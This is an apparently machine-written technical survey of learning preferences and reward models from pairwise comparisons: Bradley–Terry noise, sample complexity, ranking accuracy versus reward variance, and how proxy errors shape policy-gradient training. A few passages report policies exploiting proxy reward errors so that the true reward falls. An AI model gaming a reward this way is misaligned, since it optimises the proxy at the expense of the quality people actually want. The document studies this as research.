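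Ge and colleagues describe each alternative x by m features on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a phone's battery life and camera quality. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Someone who compares x with x′ perceives each utility with a random error and picks the alternative that seems better. This is called a random utility model. If Δ stands for the features of x′ minus those of x, the utility gap is w·Δ, and

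Pr(x′ over x) = F(w·Δ)

F(t) is the probability that the difference between the two errors is at most t. A logistic F gives the Bradley–Terry model, and a Gaussian F gives Thurstone's.

The learner sees answers about n pairs drawn at random from some source. Its prediction error is the chance that it orders a new pair from the same source incorrectly, and its parameter error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Learning is efficient if the number of comparisons needed to bring the error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows at most polynomially in m, 1/ε and 1/δ.

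### Predicting the order

Without noise, each answer shows whether w·Δ is positive or negative. The weights define a flat boundary in the space of feature differences, with "x′ is better" on one side and "x is better" on the other. Finding this boundary is called learning a halfspace, one of the oldest problems in machine learning. A linear program can find weights that agree with all the answers, and a sample of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε is enough. With 20 features, an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, this formula gives about 460 comparisons, up to a constant factor. This bound holds whatever pairs the source produces.

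With ordinary choice noise, no such guarantee holds for every source. The proof uses a source that always produces the same pair of almost equally good alternatives. A learner that orders this pair wrongly has a prediction error of 100%, because the source produces no other pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the two utilities differ by 0.01, people pick the better alternative 50.25% of the time. A majority vote then needs about 108,000 answers to be right with 95% probability, and a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many. Since the gap can be arbitrarily small, no formula in m, ε and δ can give a number of answers that is enough in every case.

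Acting on this mistake lowers utility by only 0.01, but prediction error counts a misordered pair in full, however small the difference in utility. By the ε-accuracy criterion of Alovisetti and colleagues, the same ranking is accurate for any ε above 0.01. The negative result therefore limits how finely noisy answers can separate alternatives, but it does not show that a learner with plenty of data might rank a terrible phone above an excellent one.

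Learning can be efficient again if near-ties are rare. The usual assumption is Tsybakov's noise condition, which requires the share of pairs that people get wrong with probability ½ − t or more to shrink like a power of t. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people are that unreliable only when the gap in utility is at most about 4t, so the condition holds if small gaps are uncommon. Ge and colleagues show that both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone noise satisfy it when not too many feature differences lie in any thin slice of the space or far from the centre.

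### Recovering the weights

The weights can be impossible to learn even when every answer is correct. Suppose that in every pair, one phone has both the better battery and the better camera. Everyone picks that phone, whatever their weights. Somebody who cares only about the battery, with weights (1, 0), gives the same answers as somebody who cares only about the camera, with weights (0, 1), so no amount of this data can tell them apart. The learned weights will be at least 0.7 away from one of these two.

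Prediction is trivial in this example because any weights put every pair in the right order, but only while new pairs come from the same source. If a customer later has to choose between a better battery and a better camera, the learned function's prediction is only a guess.

Bradley–Terry noise makes the same pairs informative. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for the battery and 0.2 for the camera. In one pair, the better phone leads by 0.9 on battery and 0.1 on camera, so its utility is 0.74 higher and people pick it 68% of the time. In another pair, the better phone leads by 0.1 on battery and 0.9 on camera, so its utility is 0.26 higher and people pick it 56% of the time. The utility gap equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the frequency with which people pick the better phone, so the two frequencies give two gaps, and solving the two equations gives the weights. If people never made mistakes,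 both frequencies would be 100% regardless of the size of the gaps.

Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved a general version in 2023. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and ŵ are the weights that make them most probable, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of ((ŵ − w)·Δ)²) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ))/n)

for some constant C. The left side is the root mean squared error of the predicted utility gaps over the pairs in the data, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Accurate gaps give accurate weights only if the pairs are varied enough, so the features must not always rise and fall together. Ge and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of noise distributions.

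Noise makes the order harder to learn, but it can make the weights learnable if its form is known. Even if the assumed form, F, is right, the gaps between learned utilities may not reflect how much people care, because people may answer some kinds of question more carefully than others.

### Near-ties and large gaps

The table shows how many comparisons a learner needs to find the order of a single pair under the Bradley–Terry model, and how many it needs to estimate the gap between the two values. We assume the learner finds the order by majority vote and estimates the gap from the choice frequency, with a standard error of 0.5.

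| True utility gap | How often people pick the better one | Answers needed for the right order, with 95% probability | Answers needed to estimate the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 108,000 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 20 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1 | 4,400 |

When the gap is tiny, 16 answers are enough to show that the alternatives are roughly equal, but finding out which is better takes an enormous number. When the gap is 7, as between B and C in the example with four alternatives, one answer almost always gives the correct order, but estimating the gap requires measuring how often people make a mistake that occurs in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

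Sun and colleagues find the same difficulty in neural reward models. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. But their bound on the error in a reward difference has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is close to the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, so the bound grows without limit as the choice becomes one-sided. They therefore advise comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

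*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on estimation error that depends on how noisy the rankings are. The paper uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists and divides utilities by a temperature τ, so a higher temperature means noisier rankings. For utilities between −1 and 1, the bound contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)². This factor is smallest, about 13, at a temperature near 1.35. It rises to about 400 at a temperature of 100, where rankings are almost random, and to about 49 million at 0.1, where they are almost free of noise.

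Rankings leave out the size of the differences between utilities, which matters when a system has to add up utilities over time. Suppose a platform recommends one of two restaurants, A or B, to a stream of visitors, and each visitor ranks the two without error and leaves. If 60% prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.1, always recommending A is best. If the 40% prefer B by 1 instead, always recommending B is best, even though the rankings are identical. Liu and colleagues prove that if utilities can change arbitrarily between rounds and the temperature is 0.1 or less, then for every algorithm, some sequence of utilities makes its total regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight grow in proportion to time.

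The outcome is different if people rank all the options by their average utility so far, as a regular customer might. If the temperature, which sets how noisy the rankings are, is moderate and constant, an algorithm can estimate the gaps in utility and make its average regret shrink towards zero for any sequence of utilities. This is impossible when the rankings have almost no noise.

### Choosing the questions

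So far the learner has not been able to choose which pairs to compare. If it can choose them, it can find the weights even from noise-free answers, using a kind of binary search.

Suppose a customer puts weight w on a phone's battery and 1 − w on its camera. The learner offers a choice between two phones, one ahead by a on battery and the other ahead by b on camera. The customer prefers the first phone if wa > (1 − w)b, or equivalently if w > b/(a + b). The learner starts with equal leads, which tests whether w exceeds 0.5. If it does, the learner makes the camera lead three times the battery lead, which tests whether w exceeds 0.75. For a customer with w = 0.8, the first four answers are yes, yes, no and no, which puts w between 0.75 and 0.8125. Each answer halves the interval, so after ten questions it is less than a thousandth wide.

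When there are more features, Ge and colleagues halve the remaining range of weights along one direction at a time. For m features, they need on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions to get within ε of the true weights. With 20 features and an ε of 0.01, that is fewer than 200 questions if each one cuts the range exactly in half. Halving ε then adds about one question per feature.

Researchers who study consumer choice use similar geometry. They track the polyhedron of weights that fit the answers so far and choose the next question to cut it near its centre. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that people never answer wrongly but describes two earlier ways to handle mistakes. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) allow a limited number of past answers to conflict with the rest, and Sauré and Vielma (2019) keep a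 probability distribution over the weights and update it after each answer.

Ge and colleagues handle noise by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. If the vote is too close, the search stops in that direction, because the weights are already near the dividing line. Near-ties are a problem here too, since each successful halving makes the next question harder to answer. By the end, the gap in value between the alternatives is about ε/√m, and under the Bradley–Terry model people pick the better one with probability only about 1/2 + ε/(4√m). The general bound then requires on the order of m/ε² repetitions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's result for random pairs also gives a total of order m/ε², provided that the pairs are varied enough. Ge and colleagues state that chosen questions need far fewer comparisons under Bradley–Terry noise, but this does not follow from their general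 bound. The clear advantages of choosing questions are in the noise-free case and in ensuring that the pairs involve real trade-offs.

Repeating a question helps only if the answers are independent, and a person who remembers the question will probably give the same answer. The method also has to build alternatives with exact feature values, which is possible for a hypothetical phone but hard for a chatbot's answer, whose features may be thousands of numbers from a neural network. Ge and colleagues ask how to make sure that questions about such invented alternatives are meaningful.

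### Counting only the mistakes that matter

Near-ties are no longer an obstacle if the learner doesn't have to order them correctly. Alovisetti and colleagues study how many rounds of feedback a learner needs to find an ε-accurate ranking of k items. Such a ranking may misorder two items only if their utilities differ by less than ε. In each round, a person perceives every item's utility with random error and ranks all the items by perceived utility. The errors are independent draws from the same log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or logistic, with variance at most V.

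The algorithm counts how often each item comes out above each other item until these frequencies are precise enough. It then draws an arrow from one item to another if the first came out on top clearly more than half the time. With high probability, the arrows form no cycles and include every pair with a gap of at least ε. Any ranking that follows the arrows is then good enough, so the algorithm never has to estimate a utility.

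The number of rounds is of order V/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many rounds. The number of items adds only a logarithmic factor, because each round covers all of them.

Estimating utility gaps under the Bradley–Terry model also takes a number of answers that grows with 1/ε². The ranking algorithm's advantage is that it needs an upper limit on the variance of the noise but not the exact distribution, which is required to turn frequencies into gaps.

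Learning is much slower if people name only their favourite in each round. The number of rounds needed then also grows with 1/P_min, where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. For the alternatives A to D, with utilities of 10, 9, 2 and 0 and Bradley–Terry noise, D wins about once in 30,000 rounds. To find out whether C is better than D, the learner has to wait until both have won.

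A service that shows only the best alternative does not need to wait. Saha and Gopalan (2019) reported a rate of k/ε² for the same kind of feedback, without the factor 1/P_min. Alovisetti and colleagues explain that this earlier paper measured mistakes on the scale of e^u, where differences between poor items almost vanish. On that scale, C and D differ by 6.4, while A and B differ by almost 14,000. The difficulty of learning a ranking therefore depends on how much mistakes near the bottom matter to the user of the ranking.

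### Order consistency as a training target

Under Sun and colleagues' principle of order consistency, a reward model need only preserve the true order. They apply this principle by training the model to put as many pairs as possible in the same order as the annotators did. This makes sense even if annotators make mistakes, as long as they pick the better answer in each pair more often than not, because in the long run the true order will then agree with more of their choices than any other order does.

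The formal guarantee is much more demanding because it assumes that the model agrees with nearly all annotations and that annotators are nearly always right. With error parameters of 0.05 and 0.1, for example, the model must match 99.5% of the annotations, and annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on almost all pairs. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders about 70% of pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues consider error rates of 5% to 38% realistic for human annotators, so the guarantee hardly applies in practice and the experiments are stronger evidence.

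Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model with plain classifiers. A classifier is trained on individual answers labeled "won" or "lost", without information about which answers were compared. It learns to predict the label from the answer's features, and the log-odds of winning are used as the reward. This estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent. Answers to the same prompt face the same opponents, so a better answer should win more often, and the ranking is correct if utilities drive the choices. Developers can use almost any standard classifier; Sun and colleagues tried a neural network and a method based on decision trees.

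The experiments covered six language models, two datasets (one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness), six noise levels and four amounts of data, with more than 12,000 runs. An existing reward model served as the true utility and produced the annotations, with added noise. The researchers then used each learned reward model to pick the best of 500 answers and measured the improvement in true utility.

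The classifiers did better overall, and their results fell less as the annotations became noisier, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At a fixed noise level, the classifiers did better at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. This is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, apart from a change of scale, so the model's assumption about noise was true. However, the methods were compared using best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which method gives better values. It also doesn't show what happens with human annotators, whose choices may not come from a single utility function.

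Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators are likely to make mistakes. If the difference in reward between two such answers is typically as large as the annotators' noise, annotators label only about two-thirds of the pairs correctly. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so more of the labels are correct, and reward models trained on these comparisons did better. The benefit was largest when the researchers deliberately paired similar answers, and it mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten answers with the worst. The simulated annotators could compare any two answers on one scale, but it is less clear that a person can say whether a good poem is better than a correct answer about tax.

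### What the loss function guarantees

Developers usually minimise a smooth substitute for the number of misordered pairs, called a surrogate loss, because the number itself changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. The usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that, for neural networks, almost the lowest possible surrogate loss does not in general guarantee a low ranking error.

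Their proof also uses a single pair, but here the closeness is between the texts. Everyone prefers the same answer, but the two texts are so similar that every model in the class gives them almost equal scores. A model that scores everything zero then has a logistic loss of log 2, about 0.69, almost as low as any model in the class can achieve. But it ties the two answers, which the paper counts as a ranking error.

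In the proof by Ge and colleagues, the utilities were almost equal, so the mistake lost almost no utility. Here only the scores are almost equal, so the mistake could be serious. For example, two medical answers may differ only by the word "not", and a model that gives them nearly the same score may recommend the wrong one.

Mohri and Zhong also write that the ranking error can stay high while the surrogate loss falls to zero, but their theorem only shows this when the loss approaches its lowest achievable value, which may not be zero. If the logistic loss itself is small, most pairs must be in the right order, because every tied or misordered pair adds at least 0.69 to the total. An average loss of 0.1, for example, leaves at most about 14% of pairs in the wrong order. But noisy answers keep the loss well above that level. If people pick the better answer 73% of the time, no model can get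 an average loss below about 0.58, and the same argument then guarantees very little about the order.

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to penalise the model unless it scores the preferred answer higher by at least a set margin. If every model in the class separates every pair by a margin γ, the excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ. Neural networks can't meet this condition everywhere, because their scores change continuously and must pass through a tie wherever the preference switches. The practical version adds the margin to the loss instead, and its guarantee has an extra term for how far the model falls short of the margin.

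The method sets smaller margins for answers that are closer in meaning, because a large margin between two answers that mean the same would force the model to learn a difference that doesn't exist. Mohri and Zhong applied it to direct preference optimisation, where it had a win rate of 58.5% against the standard version in comparisons of generated answers.

### When the reward depends on the sample

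All the guarantees for rankings so far assume that a single utility function underlies the choices. If the choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores can depend on which pairs people saw. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even with unlimited data, the fitted reward depends on the policy that produced the answers, because each answer's score reflects how well it did against the others in the sample.

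This can matter a lot, as the three annotators from the first section show. Their two-to-one majorities put A over B, B over C and C over A, so the fitted scores of A, B and C are equal when every pair is equally common. Suppose the pairs instead come from a policy that produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. A and C are then compared mostly with B, which usually loses to A and beats C. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore scores A at 0.48, B at 0 and C at −0.48. It predicts a 72% chance that an annotator prefers A to C, although only one of the three does.

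The same calculation ranks C first if the policy mostly produces A, and B first if it mostly produces C. A developer who repeatedly trains the policy towards the top-ranked answer, collects new comparisons and refits the reward could therefore move the policy from B to A, then to C, and back to B.

The order can change even when preferences are not circular. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C. But if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, because B wins 74% of its comparisons and A only 53%. If the policy produces C only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, the fit puts A first. Sun and colleagues' classifiers would have the same problem, since they also learn how often an answer wins. A method that minimised the number of disagreements with the annotations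 would find the majority order from either sample.

Munos and colleagues instead learn the comparisons directly, with a preference model that predicts how often people prefer one answer to another. It estimates each pair separately, so with enough data its predictions hardly depend on how often the pair occurs. Since the predictions may form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, three groups of people have preferences that form a circle. When the groups are almost equal in size, a tiny change in their sizes makes the reward-maximising policy switch completely from one answer to another, while the equilibrium policy keeps giving each answer about a third of the time. The preference model still needs data on the pairs it judges, though,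 and a policy that almost always produces B yields very few comparisons between A and C.

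## Can a reward that ranks perfectly still train a policy badly?

A reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy very slowly. The order alone determines the best unrestricted policy, which always gives the top-ranked answer. But training moves toward that policy in small steps, and the gaps between scores determine the size and direction of each step. A less accurate reward model may therefore improve the policy more in the same time.

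### One step of policy-gradient training

Developers usually train language models on a reward with policy-gradient methods. For each prompt, the policy samples a few answers and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each score, usually an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt, to get the answer's advantage. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that raw scores fluctuate widely and give noisy updates, and that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the average update.

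The simplest kind of policy, a tabular one, stores an adjustable number θ(y), the logit, for each answer y, and gives y a probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). If V is the policy's average reward, the advantage is A(y) = r(y) − V, and the average update changes the logit of y at the rate

π(y) A(y)

The factor π(y) appears because the policy has to produce an answer before the algorithm can reinforce it.

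Suppose a policy gives A, B, C and D equally often. Their true utilities are 10, 9, 2 and 0, and subtracting the average of 5.25 gives advantages of 4.75, 3.75, −3.25 and −5.25. Proxy P scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives advantages of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Both rank the four in the same order, but training on the true utilities pushes B up almost as hard as A, while training on P pushes B up only a third as hard as A.

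### Why flat rewards train slowly

Reward variance is the average squared advantage, Σ π(y) A(y)². It is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to answers the policy is likely to produce. For a tabular policy, it limits the speed of training. The average reward rises at the rate Σ π(y)² A(y)², which cannot exceed the variance because no probability exceeds 1. By similar reasoning, the average true utility cannot rise faster than the standard deviation of the proxy's scores times the standard deviation of the true utilities.

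Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a limit of this kind for language models that write an answer word by word, with or without a KL penalty. The time t needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the increase, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The limit applies to both the true reward and the proxy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. For tabular policies, the exponent is 1/2, so the same reduction makes the minimum time about 32 times longer.

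Earlier work showed that the gradient is small when the reward variance is low. That alone would not rule out fast training, since a small gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small for a while. Their result is only a lower limit on training time, so it does not guarantee fast training when the variance is high.

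### A perfect order with a poor spread

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give rewards with arbitrarily low variance. Razin and colleagues use this to construct a perfectly accurate reward model that trains a policy arbitrarily slowly. It scores all answers between 0 and 1/T in the right order, and the training time grows at least in proportion to T. They compare it with a reward model that gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near 0, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, this second model orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but it trains the policy in a time at most proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the initial probability of the good answer.

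A developer could fix the first model by multiplying its scores by T. Rescaling helps less if the scores have a normal range but separate only answers that the policy rarely gives. The following proxy, F, ranks answers in the same order as the true utility and has the same range.

| | Initial probability | True utility | Proxy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 33% | 9 | 0.2 |
| C | 33% | 2 | 0.1 |
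| D | 33% | 0 | 0 |

The reward variance is about 15 for the true utilities and 1 for F. At the start of training, the average true utility rises 46 times more slowly under F. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation only narrows the difference to a factor of 12, because most of F's variance comes from an answer that the policy gives once in a hundred tries. With a tabular policy, exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01, 180 steps on the true utilities raise the average from 3.7 to 8.4, while 180 steps on F raise it only to 3.9.

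The policy's probabilities matter as much as the scores. F would have a high variance for a policy that often produced A. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can therefore differ between policies, even if the policies start with the same average true reward. Their proof uses two reward models, each giving a high score to a different good answer and the lowest score to everything else. A policy that often produces the good answer scored highly by the first model, but almost never the other one, learns quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second.

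### Experiments with accurate and inaccurate reward models

These comparisons between reward models assume tabular policies and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. Razin and colleagues therefore also trained real language models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground-truth reward. They took prompts and pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and relabelled the preferences with ArmoRM. They trained reward models on about 33,000 examples and the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model, on about 8,000.

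They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The training pairs were the policy's own answers for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts, and answers from UltraFeedback for the rest. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This brought the scores for each of those prompts close together without changing the order of the answers, so the model was still perfectly accurate.

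To put the rewards on the same scale, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. After scaling, the reward variance within prompts was 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models, 0.26 for the ground truth and 0.11 for the flat model. The trained models correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers.

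The training method, RLOO, sampled two answers to each prompt and used the score of each as the baseline for the other, so the gap between the two scores directly determined the size of the policy update. Over six epochs, training with the flat model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the trained proxies raised the ground-truth reward more than training with the ground truth did, and this advantage was larger when the experiment was repeated with a smaller policy. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also changed less, as measured by KL divergence, in reaching a given ground-truth reward.

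The normalisation may explain part of the proxies' early lead. After normalisation, only about a quarter of the variation in the ground truth's scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which the baseline cancels. For the proxy with the highest variance, 63% was between answers to the same prompt, so its scores produced larger policy updates.

The table shows how well three measures predicted the increase in ground-truth reward after one epoch, given as Pearson correlations across the six reward models. The accuracy in the last column covers both the policy's answers and those in UltraFeedback.

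| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, average variance equalised | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The first row supports reward variance much more strongly than the other rows do. With only six reward models, one of them deliberately flat, a single model can change a correlation a lot. Combining variance with accuracy worked better than variance alone in every experiment, which makes sense because variance speeds up progress on the proxy and accuracy determines how much of that progress carries over to the true reward.

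The theory does not fully explain the third row. For that row, the researchers rescaled every reward model to the same average within-prompt variance, so the theorem no longer predicts any difference in speed. Yet the original variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in the reward used for training. Something else correlated with the original variance must therefore matter too, perhaps how evenly a reward model spreads its variance over the prompts. The flat model gave the policy almost no signal on half of them.

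### The best reward model depends on the policy

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. The largest reward model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, had 8 billion parameters. It was the best of the four for training a version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, raising the ground-truth reward by 0.32, compared with 0.27 to 0.28 for the other three. It was the worst for training Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, raising the ground-truth reward by 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the best, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Its reward variance was 0.60 for the first policy and 0.30 for the second.

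RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest increase in its own score, although it ordered only 64% to 68% of the policies' own answers correctly and was never the best by the ground truth. But many of the differences were small. For the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, all four reward models gave increases between 0.091 and 0.099, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 between runs.

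### Why not just stretch the scores?

If small gaps between rewards slow training, one obvious remedy is to magnify them. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides their advantages by the group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when seven of eight answers have equal scores and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, whether the difference is 1 or 0.001. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch instead keeps each prompt's influence proportional to its share of the variance, so prompts whose answers have nearly equal scores still have little influence.

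Magnifying the gaps also magnifies the errors in them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with GRPO's division, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Other things being equal, a prompt with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many sampled answers to keep that minimum the same. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), popular image reward models give nearly identical scores to different images for the same prompt. After normalisation, most of the training effort can go into tiny, spurious differences, so that the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

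Whether the division helps depends on how reliable the scores are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved the quality and diversity of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model, whose scores are noisy. With sparse, noise-free rewards, leaving it out made little difference. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues saw the same trends when they multiplied all scores by a constant. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between answers, but how best to raise the variance is still an open question. Replacing the scores with ranks also discards the original gaps between them.

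*MMR1* (2025) addresses the problem by favouring prompts with high reward variance during training. It proves that the expected improvement from one training step is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. The proof is about improvement in the training reward, so the method helps the true reward only as far as the two rewards agree.

### How mediocre answers trap a policy

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee good training later. In the example with F, the true utilities gave much faster progress over the first 180 steps, but almost all of it came from B becoming more likely. B starts out 33 times as likely as A, and its advantage is 5.3 compared with A's 6.3, so its logit grows about 28 times as fast. After 480 steps, the policy gives B 97% of the time, and A's probability has fallen from 1% to below 0.2%. The average utility is then close to B's utility of 9, so B has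 almost no advantage left, and A is so rare that its advantage has little effect on the updates. Moving from B to A would take more than ten million further steps.

F gives B a score of only 0.2, so A is the only answer far above the average. The policy's probability of choosing A grows slowly at first and then quickly, reaching 90% after about 900 steps. F is therefore worse for a short training run and better for a long one, although the final gain is small because A is only one unit better than B.

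Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this kind of delay can be arbitrarily long. They compare training on the true reward with training on a proxy that is identical except that it gives a mediocre answer the lowest score. If p is the initial probability of the best answer, training takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most order p^(−1) with the proxy. As p shrinks, the difference between these times grows without limit, but their proven ratio grows slowly. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 3 when p is one in a million.

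They also simulated a policy with five possible answers. The best had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy initially gave the mediocre answer half the time and the best answer 5%, 10% or 15% of the time. It first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best answer was initially rarer. When a proxy reward scored the mediocre answer −1 instead, the policy went straight to the best one. Estimating the gradients from samples gave similar results.

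Initial reward variance cannot explain this, because it is higher under the true reward, as in the example with F. The variance drops sharply during training, once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time.

The theorem covers a single prompt and assumes that raising the probability of one answer doesn't directly affect the logits of the others. But in a language model, similar answers share parameters. Shang and colleagues show that if the best and the mediocre answer have similar features, moving toward the mediocre answer may do no harm. If the features are extremely similar, giving the mediocre answer a moderate score may even be necessary for the policy to reach the best one. If the features point in opposite directions, the policy takes longer to reach the best answer and may never reach it.

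An experiment with real language models shows the same danger in partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave points only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one. The all-or-nothing reward taught it both instructions in about half of the runs in that setting, and neither in the rest. Partial credit did not cause this problem for some other pairs of instructions with unequal difficulty.

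### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues classify a proxy's errors by their effect on training. Underrating a likely but mediocre answer can help, since it keeps the policy from getting stuck on that answer. Overrating a bad but likely answer by giving it a middling score is harmful even if the best answer still scores highest, because the policy may stall on the bad one. The more familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which the policy may then exploit.

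Two kinds of error are usually harmless. Training generally makes an answer less likely if its score is below the policy's initial average, so errors in how far below the average it scores, or in how it ranks against other low-scoring answers, hardly matter. The exception is an excellent answer that the proxy mistakenly scores below the average. Errors about answers that the policy almost never gives also have little effect, because an answer's influence on the update is scaled by its probability. However, the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is useful only for short training.

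### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary rank accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores some of the benign ones. For a prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the reward model r passes if

r(y⁻) < max(r(y⁺), V̄)

where V̄ is the average score of ten answers sampled from the policy before training. Suppose V̄ is 5 and the reward model gives the preferred answer 1 and the rejected one 2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will make both answers less likely. If the rejected answer scores 6, both measures count a mistake. The measure also forgives an error that pushes an excellent answer below the average, since a ranking alone doesn't show how good the preferred answer is.

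To test the measure, they trained four small language models on UltraFeedback prompts with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table compares the two kinds of accuracy, using figures calculated from the paper's published results. The first two numeric columns give Spearman rank correlations with the increase in ground-truth reward. The last two give the share of the best available increase that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

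| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improved the correlations for the two Llama models but made little difference for the other two. For Qwen, a base model without instruction tuning, the two measures were almost identical because V̄ hardly ever excused a mistake. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy was likely to produce, but this didn't help consistently.

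Neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted how badly one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, would train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It ordered 83% of the pairs correctly and gave OLMo the largest average improvement of all 13 reward models. But training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it lowered the ground-truth reward by 1.9, while training with the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones less than 1% of the time. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for this policy was 85%, in the middle of the range for the 13 models.

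## Should reinforcement learning use only the ranks?

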